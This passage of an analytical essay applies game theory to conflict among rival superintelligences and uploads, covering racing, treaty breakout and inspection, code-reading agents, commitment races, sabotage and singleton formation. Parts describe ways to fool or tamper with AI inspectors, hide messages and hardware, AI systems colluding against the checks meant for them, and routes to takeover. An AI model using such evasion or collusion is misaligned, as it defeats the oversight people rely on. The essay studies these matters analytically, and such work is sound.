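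One way to change them is to share the prize. By Tan's formula, promising the loser 40 percent of the prize would make each side in the first example wait until deployment was worthwhile for the two of them together. But the model gives the loser nothing because the winner can dominate everyone else, and a winner that powerful could break its promise. Tan's other remedy is a large deposit that a developer forfeits by deploying an uncertified system. This requires an authority that could hold the deposit, and rival superintelligences might not have one.

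### Would the rival move anyway?

The comparison with Tan's numbers leaves out a third outcome, in which nobody deploys and both sides get 0. Let *q* be the chance that the rival will deploy if A waits. If a disaster means a loss of 100, waiting is worth −20*q* and deploying is worth −6, so A should wait if *q* is below 30 percent. If it means a loss of 1,000, that threshold rises to 93 percent. A worse disaster therefore gives A more reason to wait, unless A is certain that its rival will deploy.

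This assumption separates the two papers. Tan acknowledges it, explaining that Abraham and colleagues model the choice before a race begins, whereas in a race already under way the rival's acceleration is the default. The papers agree on that point. In the table based on Abraham and colleagues, if the rival accelerates, A gains 24 by accelerating too, however large *c* is.

The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that the rival is certain to deploy, and a small doubt can undo it. In the second example, A would wait if it saw even an 8 percent chance that its rival would hold back. But the rival would have to hold back for good, and a rival with a 5 percent chance of deploying in any given month has a 95 percent chance of deploying within five years. However, time may also make the technology safer. In Tan's model, the chance of disaster shrinks exponentially with research time,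 so if both sides doubled the time they spent on safety, a 20 percent risk would fall to 4 percent.

When countries choose repeatedly, restraint becomes harder to maintain as AGI approaches. Abraham and colleagues let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. With *c* set to 10 in their payoffs, accelerating alone is worth 14 more than restraint if AGI arrives that round. If the chance of arrival is 10 percent per round, restraint is stable as long as it is worth at least 1.6 more than acceleration in rounds when AGI doesn't arrive. If the chance is 50 percent, it must be worth at least 14 more.

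*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma (also called a stag hunt). It argues that a system able to defeat any army, as the usual case for racing assumes, would also be the most dangerous one to lose control of. Rivals might go to war to stop it, and whoever controlled it could overthrow their own government. Even the winner would probably regret the race, so a state that expected others to hold back would hold back too. In the paper's illustrative table, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1, and holding back alone 0. By the threshold formula, a state with these payoffs should race only if it is more than 89 percent sure that its rival will.

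Those payoffs are only illustrative, and the conclusion can easily change. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, a state sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that its rival will build one if it doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds, despite the threat to humanity. Better evidence that the rival would hold back could reverse that decision.

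### Pausing while a rival races

The cancellation also requires that A's own restraint does not reduce the risk. The model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* drops this assumption. In it, if a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of disaster. A state that pauses to work on safety is less likely to win, but causes no disaster if it does.

In one version of the model, if two states are equally capable and defeat is worth nothing to either, a state that pauses while its rival races still wins 18 percent of the time. Pausing therefore cuts the chance of disaster from 15 percent to about 12 percent. That small reduction is worth the lost chance of victory if a disaster would be bad enough.

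| Cost of disaster, compared with the value of victory | What the two states do |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.6 times | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 times | Each does what it expects the other to do |
| More than 8.9 times | Both pause, whatever they expect |

If the technology is less predictable, racing gives a smaller advantage, and the two dividing lines fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. The paper cites expert statements, polls and new safety institutes as evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control, which would move them down the table.

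However, the "pause" in this model is more like careful development than a halt, since a state that pauses can still win. If pausing meant stopping, the racing rival would always win and the chance of disaster would stay at 15 percent. The expected harm from disaster would again be the same whether the state paused or raced, so racing would be the better reply to a racing rival. The model therefore supports a unilateral slowdown more than a unilateral stop.

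In the model, a careful leader can also face a reckless laggard. Suppose the leader would win 90 percent of the time if both went at the same pace. If a disaster would be between about 1 and 3.7 times as bad as victory would be good, the leader pauses even though the laggard races, and the pause doesn't lead the laggard to stop. Cutting corners raises the laggard's chance of winning from 10 to 33 percent.

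### When the race invites an attack

A leader in that position has an obvious reason to disable the laggard, although the model doesn't include that option. The laggard's carelessness is a threat even if the laggard isn't hostile or planning an attack.

Suppose that, in the stag hunt where peace is worth 50 and a lone strike 45, peace means a race that could end in a disaster that ruins both sides, and a strike would end the race. If the chance of disaster is above 10 percent, peace is worth less than 45, so A should attack even if it is certain that its rival won't. A race can therefore turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma even if neither side builds any weapons.

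Katzke and Futerman argue that if spies can steal the leader's work, its rival will keep up, and if they can't, the rival may see no way to protect itself except to attack before the project is finished. They think a state could avoid this danger only if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, if it could hide the project, or if its rivals still expected to win. Rivals would still expect to win only in a close race, which leaves little time for safety. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, analyzes a series of games between the United States and China. He finds that adding decisive new weapons, repeated play or preemptive strikes makes each side more competitive and the situation less stable, but that adding shared risks that accumulate over time could make cooperation possible.

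A strike that only delays the rival may leave both sides worse off, because the race would resume between bitter enemies. In the table for *Racing to the Precipice*, when two teams know each other's abilities, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from 23 to 42 percent.

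## Treaties between rivals who can cheat

If a race leaves both sides worse off, A and B have a reason to sign a treaty that limits it. They might agree, for example, to cap the number of copies each may run. But this creates a commitment problem, because each side would gain by secretly exceeding the cap. The treaty can protect A only if A can detect B's cheating and respond before B has won.

### Catching a cheat in time

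Breakout time is how long a violator needs to gain a winning advantage after it starts to cheat. Detection time is how long A takes to notice, and response time is how long A then takes to stop B or catch up. The treaty stops a determined cheat only if

detection time + response time < breakout time.

Suppose the caps are equal, and B would need 16 times its permitted copies to overwhelm A. Once B ignores the cap, its hardware and copies double every two days, so breakout takes four doublings, or 8 days. If inspectors come once a week, B can start just after they leave. They find the extra copies on day 7, and A needs two more days to respond, so its response comes a day too late. With daily inspections, A knows by day 1 and has responded by day 3.

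If B's copies double every 12 hours, breakout takes only two days, and daily inspection fails as well. Even continuous inspection would leave A no margin, because a two-day response would end just as B reached its goal.

Instead of attacking, A could drop its own cap and start copying itself at the same speed, which would stop B's lead from growing. If each side doubled every two days and inspections were daily, B would stay about 2.8 times as large as A. With weekly inspections, it would stay about 23 times as large. With daily inspections but doubling every 12 hours, it would stay 64 times as large.

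Weekly inspection fails partly because B knows the timetable. Suppose inspectors instead arrive unannounced, with a one-in-seven chance each day. They come no more often on average, but B now has only a 40 percent chance of going undetected for the six days in which discovery would still be early enough. If winning is worth 100 to B, keeping the treaty 70, and getting caught 40, cheating is worth about 64 on average, so B does better to comply. With these values, inspections need only keep B's chance of escaping detection below 50 percent to deter it from cheating.

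A may take longer than two days to respond. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US research institute sceptical of arms control, complains that the US government is usually reluctant to act on violations and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If A spent a week arguing about the evidence, daily inspection would no longer be enough. A could make its response automatic, but it would also respond to false alarms, which is how the spiral in Schelling's model of warning systems began.

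Better technology can also shorten the doubling time, so a treaty that works this year may fail next year even if everyone has obeyed it. Rivals therefore have reason to agree on limits early. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that states halt dangerous advances in AI while keeping the safe applications they already have. A comparable halt among uploads would have to come while breakout was still slow.

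### What inspectors give away

States have seldom accepted frequent inspection, though it seems an easy remedy for cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains this with a model in which one state may arm in secret and another tries to monitor it. Inspection has to reveal enough to show that the first state is complying, but it also reveals where that state's forces are and how to attack them. If the monitoring state learns too much, it may do better to attack than to keep the treaty.

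In an earlier example, B had five armed sites, each with a 10 percent chance of surviving an attack. This gave B a 41 percent chance of being able to hit back, above the roughly 35 percent needed for peace. If an inspector visits one site and A can then be sure of destroying it, B's chance falls to 34 percent, so B can't safely open even one. With ten sites, B could safely open five but not six. A deal is then possible if A would accept seeing four, but not if it insists on seven.

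Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq faced this choice after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared that the United States would use the results to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured anyone, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, the great powers' most successful agreement limited only large warships, which spies could count without inspections. The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries.

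They also find that if inspection revealed only whether B was arming, the two sides could always make a deal, even if B could arm quickly and A could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, A would be no worse off if B cheated than without a treaty, and compliance would save both sides the cost of an arms race. The breakout condition therefore determines whether A could stop B from winning by cheating, not whether B would want to cheat. However, the model assumes that an attempt to arm is unlikely to succeed in any one period, which is a poor fit for an upload that could break out in two days.

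The conflict between transparency and security is worst for weapons that are small, quick to produce and hard to tell from civilian goods, as copies of an upload are. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control for similar reasons, since inspectors would have to look into both military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel whose rules keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for instance by requiring different hardware. Uploads could adopt a similar rule and run permitted copies only on marked machines. An inspector who found a copy on any other machine could then identify a violation without knowing what the copy was doing.

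### Inspectors who forget

Shulman's proposal for a treaty between two superorganisms uses copying to reduce this conflict. After a visit, an operator can restore a software inspector from a copy saved beforehand, so it no longer knows things a human inspector would remember, such as the location of a missile.

Each side contributes copies of its own members to a joint team, which enters both territories to watch and test the inhabitants, perhaps with one inspector for every resident. Shulman would run the inspectors inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering, and let every member of the coalition examine what their sensors record. Each inspector has its own way to warn the outside world, so neither side's inspectors can silence the other's. All messages are short and public, which makes it hard to hide a code in them. Operators regularly reset the inspectors to saved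 states, so that what they have seen can't help anyone plan an attack, other than one to punish a violation.

The limit on messages matters because a little information can do great damage. Specifying a place on Earth to within ten metres takes about 42 bits, so a message of 100 freely chosen letters could hide the locations of about 11 sites. If inspectors could send only "compliant" or "violation" once a day, a spy would need six weeks to transmit one location, and about half of the messages would have to be false alarms.

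*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests something similar for states. AI systems would examine code and commands inside a data centre and report only whether it was building a forbidden model. The paper describes the idea as speculative but increasingly plausible.

Hidden hardware is a serious test for both schemes, because inspectors can examine only the machines they know about. Writing a copy onto a waiting machine may take minutes, so B could fill a secret stock of computers almost at once. The table assumes that B again needs 16 times its permitted number of copies and that A takes two days to respond.

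| Machines ready when B starts to cheat | Doubling time | Breakout time | Weekly inspection | Daily inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough for the permitted copies | 2 days | 8 days | Too late | In time |
| Enough for 4 times as many | 2 days | 4 days | Too late | In time |
| Enough for 8 times as many | 2 days | 2 days | Too late | Too late |
| Enough for the permitted copies | 12 hours | 2 days | Too late | Too late |

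If B had enough hidden machines to run 16 times as many minds, it could break out almost immediately. A treaty therefore has to limit computers as well as minds, and inspectors would have to track machines from the factory onward, which is easier if there are few factories. Hendrycks and colleagues note that few companies can make the chips that run the most advanced AI, but a superintelligence might find another way to build them.

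A high cap on copies makes hidden hardware less dangerous. If B secretly had hardware for a million extra copies, it could run 101 times the permitted number under a cap of 10,000, but only 1.1 times under a cap of ten million. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban.

Tampering is harder to rule out. A's inspectors would run on computers in B's territory, with power and sensors that B might control. Anyone can read the open-source program that protects them, but the code doesn't show what the chip is doing. B could feed the inspectors false images, or replace A's copies with altered ones that always report that B is complying. The two sides could build ten identical machines together, choose one at random to use and take the other nine apart. If B had altered one of the ten, A would have a 90 percent chance of finding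 it. This check can't detect tampering after the machine is installed, so somebody would still have to guard it.

The resets that protect B's secrets could also help B cheat. If B finds a trick that fools an inspector, the same trick will work after every reset, and the inspector won't remember the other tricks B has tried. Using more copies of the same mind adds little protection. If each inspector has a 20 percent chance of missing a violation, ten copies of one saved state might all miss it 20 percent of the time, while ten different inspectors whose errors were independent would almost never all miss it. A joint team should therefore include many different minds and keep public records so that results can be compared from one day to the next.

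Shulman's scheme reduces what A learns by inspecting B, but A also takes a risk by sending its inspectors. If B breaks the protective program, it can steal working copies of A's people.

### Agents that can read each other's code

Inspectors look for forbidden machines and copies. Software agents might also check each other's intentions by reading the code that decides what each will do. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) showed how this could produce cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

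Each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing whether to wait or attack. Suppose A submits the instruction "if the other program is identical to this one, wait; otherwise, attack", and B submits the same. The programs match, so both wait and each player gets 3. If B submits anything else, A's program attacks, and B can get at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing only its own program, which makes the pair a program equilibrium. The players don't need to trust each other or expect to meet again.

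But peace that depends on identical wording is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, a 2016 paper on agents with limited computing power, points out that adding an irrelevant comment to one program would make the other attack it. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues designed programs that avoid this problem. Their FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects, which here means attacking.

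Two FairBots will cooperate rather than wait forever for each other to go first. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic: if a suitable formal system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can also prove S. Let S be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If S had a proof, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, so S would be true. The system can prove this from the two programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove S. Each FairBot therefore finds the proof it needs and cooperates. No opponent can exploit a FairBot, provided that the system proves only true statements.

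Barasz and colleagues considered it a defect that FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally. Their PrudentBot cooperates with FairBots and other PrudentBots, but defects against unconditional cooperators. An upload that renounced violence completely would therefore be safe from a FairBot but not from a PrudentBot. To be safe from both, it would have to be willing to fight an aggressor.

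These programs are a few lines long, whereas a scanned brain has billions of neurons that its makers may not understand, so a rival could hardly prove theorems about it. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposes a program that simulates its opponent instead. With a small probability, say 5 percent, the program cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent does. When two such programs meet, each simulation can start another, but the chain ends after an average of 19 simulations, and both programs cooperate.

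A simple version of this method, in which each rival simulates the others before deciding whether to cooperate, fails with three rivals. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) calls the result a "hydra" because each simulation starts nearly two more on average. If each simulation has a 5 percent chance of stopping without starting others, the tenth level alone would contain about 600. Simulating an upload also means running a copy of its mind, so each upload would have to give that copy to rivals it fears.

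Rivals could instead show each other something simpler than a mind. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a research plan at the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni suggests that AIs might make credible commitments through subordinate agents that must follow instructions others can audit. Two uploads could each put their weapons under the control of a short program and let the other read it.

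Even partial knowledge of each other may help programs cooperate. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, ran prisoner's dilemmas in which each program had only a belief about what its opponent's program was. Greater transparency allowed more cooperation to be sustained, and more cooperation also emerged when successful programs spread at the expense of others. Duclaux and colleagues regard this as a danger where AI systems are supposed to check each other, since the systems may collude. Joint inspection teams could also collude if their members put each other's interests ahead of those of the rivals that sent them.

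Results for simple programs may not carry over to complicated ones. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) found in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that even a single game between fully transparent agents can have a counterintuitive outcome, and that such games remain poorly understood. Rivals might agree to a pair of treaty programs and be surprised by what the programs do.

### Is this the code that runs?

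Tennenholtz assumes that a shared computer runs the programs the players submit. Rivals with their own computers could show each other one program and run another. Tennenholtz also notes that the shared computer need not be able to carry out the actions it selects, so a program might select peace while its owner launches the missiles by hand.

In the prisoner's dilemma, fairly weak proof that a rival is peaceful can be enough to make honesty worthwhile. Suppose A thinks there is a probability *g* that B's peaceful program is genuine, and that B will otherwise attack. If A honestly submits the same program, it gets 3 when B is genuine and 0 when B isn't, or 3*g* on average. If A openly submits an attacking program, B attacks too, and A gets 1. Honesty is therefore better if *g* is above one third.

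But if A can fake its own program, it can show B the peaceful one and attack anyway. A then gets 4 when B is genuine and 1 when it isn't, or 3*g* + 1 on average. That is better than honesty at any value of *g*, even if A is certain that B is genuine. So besides believing the other, each side must be unable to fake its own code and know that its rival can't either.

Rivals could try to achieve this with jointly built machines that control the weapons, but they would again have to rule out tampering and hidden duplicates. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study commitments that others can verify afterwards, without having read the code in advance. Such commitments could work for promises to pay for computers or share research results, because a victim can stop dealing with a partner that breaks its word. They offer little protection against a surprise attack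 that destroys the victim.

### Racing to commit first

Even if both sides submit their true code, the resulting peace may be unfair. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any outcome that the players' strategies can produce, provided each player gets at least what it could secure when the others try to punish it. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1. A could therefore submit a program that attacks half the time if B always waits, and every time otherwise. A would average 3.5 and B only 1.5. B would still do better to accept these terms than to fight, but each side would prefer to be the one setting them.

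*The Commitment Races problem* argues that this gives agents a reason to commit as early as possible. It compares the situation to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other has to swerve, but if both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

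DiGiovanni gives an example in which two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a contested resource. Neither can immediately verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before discovering that their demands total 120 percent.

Suppose two flexible agents would get 50 each, a committed agent would get 60 and a flexible opponent 40, and two committed agents would fight and end with 20 each. If *p* is the chance that B has already committed, committing is worth 60 − 40*p* to A and staying flexible is worth 50 − 10*p*, so A should commit if *p* is below one third. A is therefore most tempted to make an aggressive demand when it expects B to hold back, whereas in a stag hunt A attacks because it expects B to attack. If each agent independently commits at random a third of the time, neither can do better by choosing differently, and they fight in one case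 out of nine.

Greater intelligence may not prevent this. An agent that thinks for longer may choose a wiser commitment, but it also gives its rival time to commit first. *The Commitment Races problem* imagines two AIs that each commit early to punishing bullies but define a fair demand slightly differently. When they meet years later, each regards the other as a bully, and neither can change its mind. People make such threats too, but they can usually back down. An agent that can rewrite its own code may be able to remove that option. The essay presents such a conflict as a serious possibility rather than the likely outcome.

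A treaty could reduce the danger by requiring every commitment to stay reversible for a fixed period after it is published. Both sides would then have time to notice incompatible demands, unless one had already committed in secret. Fast uploads could make the period short, but not shorter than the time a signal takes to travel between them.

DiGiovanni's agenda is about another remedy, the safe Pareto improvement. This is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. For example, A and B might agree that if their demands conflict, they will simulate a war and obey the result. If each has an even chance of winning the whole 100, a failed negotiation is now worth 50 to each instead of 20.

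However, less destructive conflict encourages larger demands. Demanding 60 is now better by 10 points whatever B does, so both sides demand it every time. This does them no harm if the loser of the simulation accepts the result. If the loser refuses, both are committed to demands that lead to a real war. DiGiovanni therefore examines conditions under which agents would make the same demands they would have made if the other side hadn't joined the scheme. A realistic simulation would also require both sides to reveal their weapons, which they might refuse to do for the same reasons they might refuse inspection.

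### Enforcing restraint by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that states will obey a treaty without the threat of force. They argue that a state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to disable the project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. The rivals would start with espionage and covert sabotage, and could escalate to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and wider hostilities.

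Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists, because data centres are easy to attack and hard to protect. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long, and insiders or hackers could still damage it. To keep the threat of sabotage from causing a wider war, they want states to make clear in advance what they would do at each stage of escalation, and to build data centres far from cities. The threat would also give each side leverage to demand inspections, which could show that an ordinary commercial data centre wasn't worth attacking.

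In the breakout condition, sabotage is a way to shorten the response time. It works less well against a rival that can rebuild quickly. If A destroys 90 percent of B's computers, and B's remaining factories can double its computers every two days, B recovers in less than a week. If they can double them every 12 hours, B recovers in about 40 hours. A would then have to destroy the factories too, or keep attacking, and either would be hard to distinguish from a war.

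In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND rejects the strategy more generally. He argues that neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. It is also unclear what would trigger an attack, since no obvious threshold separates ordinary progress from a bid for dominance. If each side is watching for a moment that neither can define, a mistake could start a war. If one side's intelligence service has a 5 percent chance each month of mistaking ordinary progress for a bid for dominance, it has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

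Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could disarm the other, whereas MAIM relies on a constant readiness to strike first. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, and avoid falling far behind. Above all, he argues, they should make their societies and computers resilient by dispersing, hiding and defending the most important systems.

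This alternative depends on how superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects thousands of small steps, with faster progress in some fields than in others, so no single moment would give one side complete control. He accepts that leaders might act differently if they faced one decisive threshold. Uploads that double every few days could create such a threshold, which makes restraint harder for them to sustain than for the states he has in mind.

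Resilience also makes cheating easier. If B disperses and hides its computers, A has less to gain from a first strike but will also take longer to find and stop a violation. Karl Mueller writes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a state can't maximise both "protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure". One compromise would be to protect the means of retaliation and stored backups while leaving chip factories and large data centres exposed. Each side could then survive an attack and punish it, but neither could multiply in secret. This only works if the two kinds of hardware are separate, because a hidden site with enough computers to retaliate could also be the start of a breakout.

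### Making peace worth more

Inspections and threats make cheating less attractive. Making peace more attractive also helps, because a treaty then needs less inspection. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that law could make peace more attractive to humans and AI systems with conflicting goals. They think the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma by default.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving such AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A right not to be harmed would have little effect by itself, because it would give neither side anything to lose by fighting. Contracts and property would let the two sides make many small trades over a long period, and Salib and Goldstein argue that these trades would benefit both sides far more than war would.

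Repeated trade can support cooperation even when cheating brings a short-term gain. Suppose each exchange has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, and a player that cheats once gets no cooperation afterwards. A cheater gains 1 point immediately but loses 2 in every later round, so honesty is better if the chance of another round is always above one in three. But this works only if the victim survives to withhold its cooperation, and a successful first strike would eliminate the victim.

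The trade then has to be worth more than conquest. In the earlier example about captured computers, trade was worth 10 to A, and A did better by attacking if it could capture more than 15 percent of B's machines. If reliable contracts raised the value of trade to 60, A would have to capture more than 65 percent to do better by attacking. More valuable trade can therefore make up for some weakness in computer security.

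It is less clear what a superintelligence would want to buy. Salib and Goldstein reply that trade depends on comparative advantage, so a party gains by concentrating on what it does best even if it could do everything better than its partner. For example, an AI that wanted to find prime numbers but had too few chips might pay humans to maintain its servers so that it could use every chip for mathematics. The usual objection is that an AI may soon have no use for human labour because it can copy itself or build specialised workers. Salib and Goldstein accept that profitable trade may not last, but expect it to last longer than most people assume.

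Among uploads, this argument depends on how much the rivals differ. Two uploads with different skills could profit from trade, unless one could steal a copy of the other and get the same work without paying. Copies of the same mind would have similar skills, so they would have less to trade, apart from energy, materials or computing time.

Contracts also need enforcement. A human and an AI that live under one government can take a dispute to court, and the court can seize the loser's property. Two uploads, A and B, that each control a country have no such court. If B grows until it could safely take everything A owns, their contracts will protect A only as long as B profits from the trade or some third party is strong enough to penalize B for breaking them.

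## One governing arrangement over all the rivals

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that peace always needs a common power strong enough to punish those who break their promises. Without one, he thought, people attack each other even when most would rather not.

Hobbes listed three motives for attack: gain, fear and reputation. Fear affects the most people, because even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or with help. Nobody is safe, so the sensible precaution is to overpower others before they become a threat. A few people who enjoy conquest are enough to start this, because everyone else has to arm against them. Baliga and Sjöström's example, in which a 1 percent chance of meeting an aggressor leads everyone to attack, works in much the same way. Promises don't help, since whoever keeps a promise first can't be sure the other side will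 follow. Hobbes's remedy was for everyone to hand the right to use force, except in immediate self-defence, to a single sovereign.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each superintelligence got 50 in peace, 51 for striking alone, 20 if both struck and 10 for being struck. Suppose a sovereign acts as a guard that stops a lone attack with probability *g*, leaving the victim with 50 and the attacker with 10, but can do nothing if both strike at once. A lone strike is then worth 51 − 41*g* on average, and being struck is worth 10 + 40*g*. Once *g* is above about 2.4 percent, peace is better than a surprise attack. Once it is above 25 percent, even a rival that is certain of being attacked does better to wait, so waiting is the dominant strategy. A guard that fails most of the time can therefore remove the fear of attack, if both sides trust the figure.

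### What the guard needs

The guard must be stronger than any coalition likely to defy it. Suppose A has 40 units of strength, B, C and D have 20 each, and the stronger side always wins. Each gives the same share of its strength to the guard. The table shows how large that share must be.

| Coalition that defies the guard | If the other members stay neutral | If the other members help the guard |
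|---|---|---|
| A alone | 29% | Nothing |
| A and one other | 38% | 17% |
| A and two others | 44% | 38% |
| All four | 50% | 50% |

If a guard has more than half of everyone's combined strength, the members can't overthrow it, even if it turns on them. If it has between 44 and 50 percent, it can defeat any three of the four members but not all four, so they can still overthrow it by uniting.

The rivals must also be safer inside the arrangement than outside it. Hobbes could assume this because he thought people were roughly equal, but a superintelligence with a long lead may have little to fear. In the lag model, victory was worth 100, leaving others alone was worth 70 and a failed attack was worth 60. If membership is also worth 70, a rival with a 20 percent chance of defeating everyone should join, since attacking has an expected value of only 68. A rival with a 90 percent chance should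 refuse, since attacking has an expected value of 96. Hobbes's argument therefore applies best to rivals that are close in power.

Hobbes himself didn't call for a world government. He thought kings were always ready for war with each other, but that their subjects could still work and prosper within their borders. Superintelligences that could destroy each other in a day would be more like the individuals he described living in fear of each other without a government than like his kings.

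### Conquest, merger and law

A common power could arise through conquest, merger or a framework of law, and any of these could lead to a singleton. By Bostrom's definition, a singleton must control major matters such as taxation and territory, but it could be a machine that enforces a few rules and is otherwise almost undetectable.

An attacker gains more from conquest if it can run copies of itself on the machines it captures. Hoffman's *Paths to singleton* describes two defences. Potential victims could build hardware that becomes useless when captured. They could also agree to punish conquerors, but if punishment takes time, an aggressor might seize enough to defend itself against all of them before they act.

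A merger would avoid the fighting. Hoffman imagines a weaker agent that controls 30 percent of the pair's combined resources. The stronger agent rewrites its own goals so that it will spend up to 30 percent of the total on what the weaker one wanted. Once the two merge into a single agent with those goals, neither can break the deal. This would solve the commitment problem, provided the weaker agent can check the rewritten goals before it surrenders. Uploads would find this harder, because an emulated brain may have no separate list of goals to edit.

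Rivals under a shared law keep their different aims and much of their strength. In *Prefer Law To Values*, Hanson argues that people should want, above all, for future robots to share a law with humans for settling disputes, so that nobody turns to predation or revolution. If much more capable robots use the same law among themselves as with people, Hanson thinks humans could live comfortably on their property for a long time. This might work partly because robots that robbed humans would weaken the rules that protect robots from each other. But robots could still make an exception that allowed robbing humans, if all of them could recognise it and trust it to go no further.

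### How several superintelligences might unite

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers how a singleton might form even if several superintelligences exist at first. One way is through a second technological leap. For example, uploads might develop a self-improving AI, and the first group to succeed could overpower the rest. Since digital researchers may work thousands of times faster than people, a lead of a few days could be decisive. At 1,000 times human speed, a group that finishes two days early has about five and a half years of thinking time before any rival has the new system. The advantage disappears if spies copy discoveries as quickly as researchers make them.

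*Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of a later chapter, suggests that the second leap, from uploads to AI, should be less explosive because the uploads would already be numerous and fast compared with the new AI. But it adds that being first to emulation could lengthen a group's lead and let it develop AI with little disturbance. Peace among uploads may therefore be temporary, and a rival that expects to lose the race to AI has a reason to strike before it begins.

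A single governing arrangement could also arise if one organisation grew much larger than human ones can. Human states and companies stop growing partly because their members pursue their own interests and have to be supervised. Bostrom argues that digital organisations could reduce this problem by giving every member the same final goal, as in Shulman's superorganisms. The members needn't be copies of one person. Beren (2026), in an essay labelled "wildly speculative", expects AIs to communicate and coordinate much more easily than humans, which might let one organisation keep growing until it absorbed the rest.

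The peaceful route is a treaty, which could prevent wars and wasteful races and would suit agents that want only a limited amount of resources. Suppose a treaty offers one agent, A, 30 percent of all resources, while a war would destroy 20 percent of them and give A an even chance of winning the rest. If A values every unit equally, it fights, because war would win it 40 percent on average. If A has no use for more than 30 percent, it prefers the treaty, which guarantees everything it wants, while war offers only an even chance of getting it.

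Bostrom allows that advanced agents might find a treaty hard to verify. They would have new methods of inspection but also new ways to hide, and minds designing a weapon in software might leave little physical trace. Reliable lie detection would help, but a leader could order subordinates to cheat in secret and then erase the memory of giving the order. An upload could erase it by restoring itself from a backup made the day before. Regular tests for any intention to cheat might prevent this if they began before anyone had done it.

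Enforcement might be easier for such agents than for humans. The parties could jointly design an independent agency with enough force to defeat any of them. To protect their vital interests, it would have to be what Bostrom calls a "global superintelligent Leviathan". Its designers might be superintelligent, which would improve their chances of building an agency that reliably served them all. The parties could still quarrel over how to divide the gains, and an agent able to make unbreakable commitments might demand nearly everything. Bostrom sees no clear reason why such bargaining would delay a treaty for long if the parties were ever going to reach one. If they never do, one side may conquer the others, or the conflict may go on indefinitely.

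Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He bases this partly on a long trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nations and international bodies. But a world state would be the first in that series to have no outside competitors.

### Hanson's doubts about scale

That missing competition is one reason Hanson is sceptical of global government. *Superintelligence 17* calls him perhaps the loudest proponent of the view that several powers will last. Nations often unite against outside threats, and a world government would have none, so he expects it to inspire less loyalty and more local complaints. He also expects large organisations to promise more than they can deliver. Large countries have larger internal markets, which should make them more efficient than small ones, but overall they aren't, so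 Hanson infers that their governments must be considerably less efficient. He thinks a world government is quite likely to be tried soon and to end badly.

His reply to Shulman, *Shulman On Superorgs*, applies the same doubt to uploads. He accepts that organisations of uploads may be somewhat larger than human ones, but sees no reason why they should grow to include a whole civilisation.

Hanson's evidence comes from human governments that run schools, courts and armies. A guard that only prevents attacks might avoid most of their waste, but if any hidden stock of computers could hold an army of uploads, it would have to watch every chip factory and data centre. Hanson also prefers contract and property law to shared values, but courts can't enforce that law against a rival that can destroy them.

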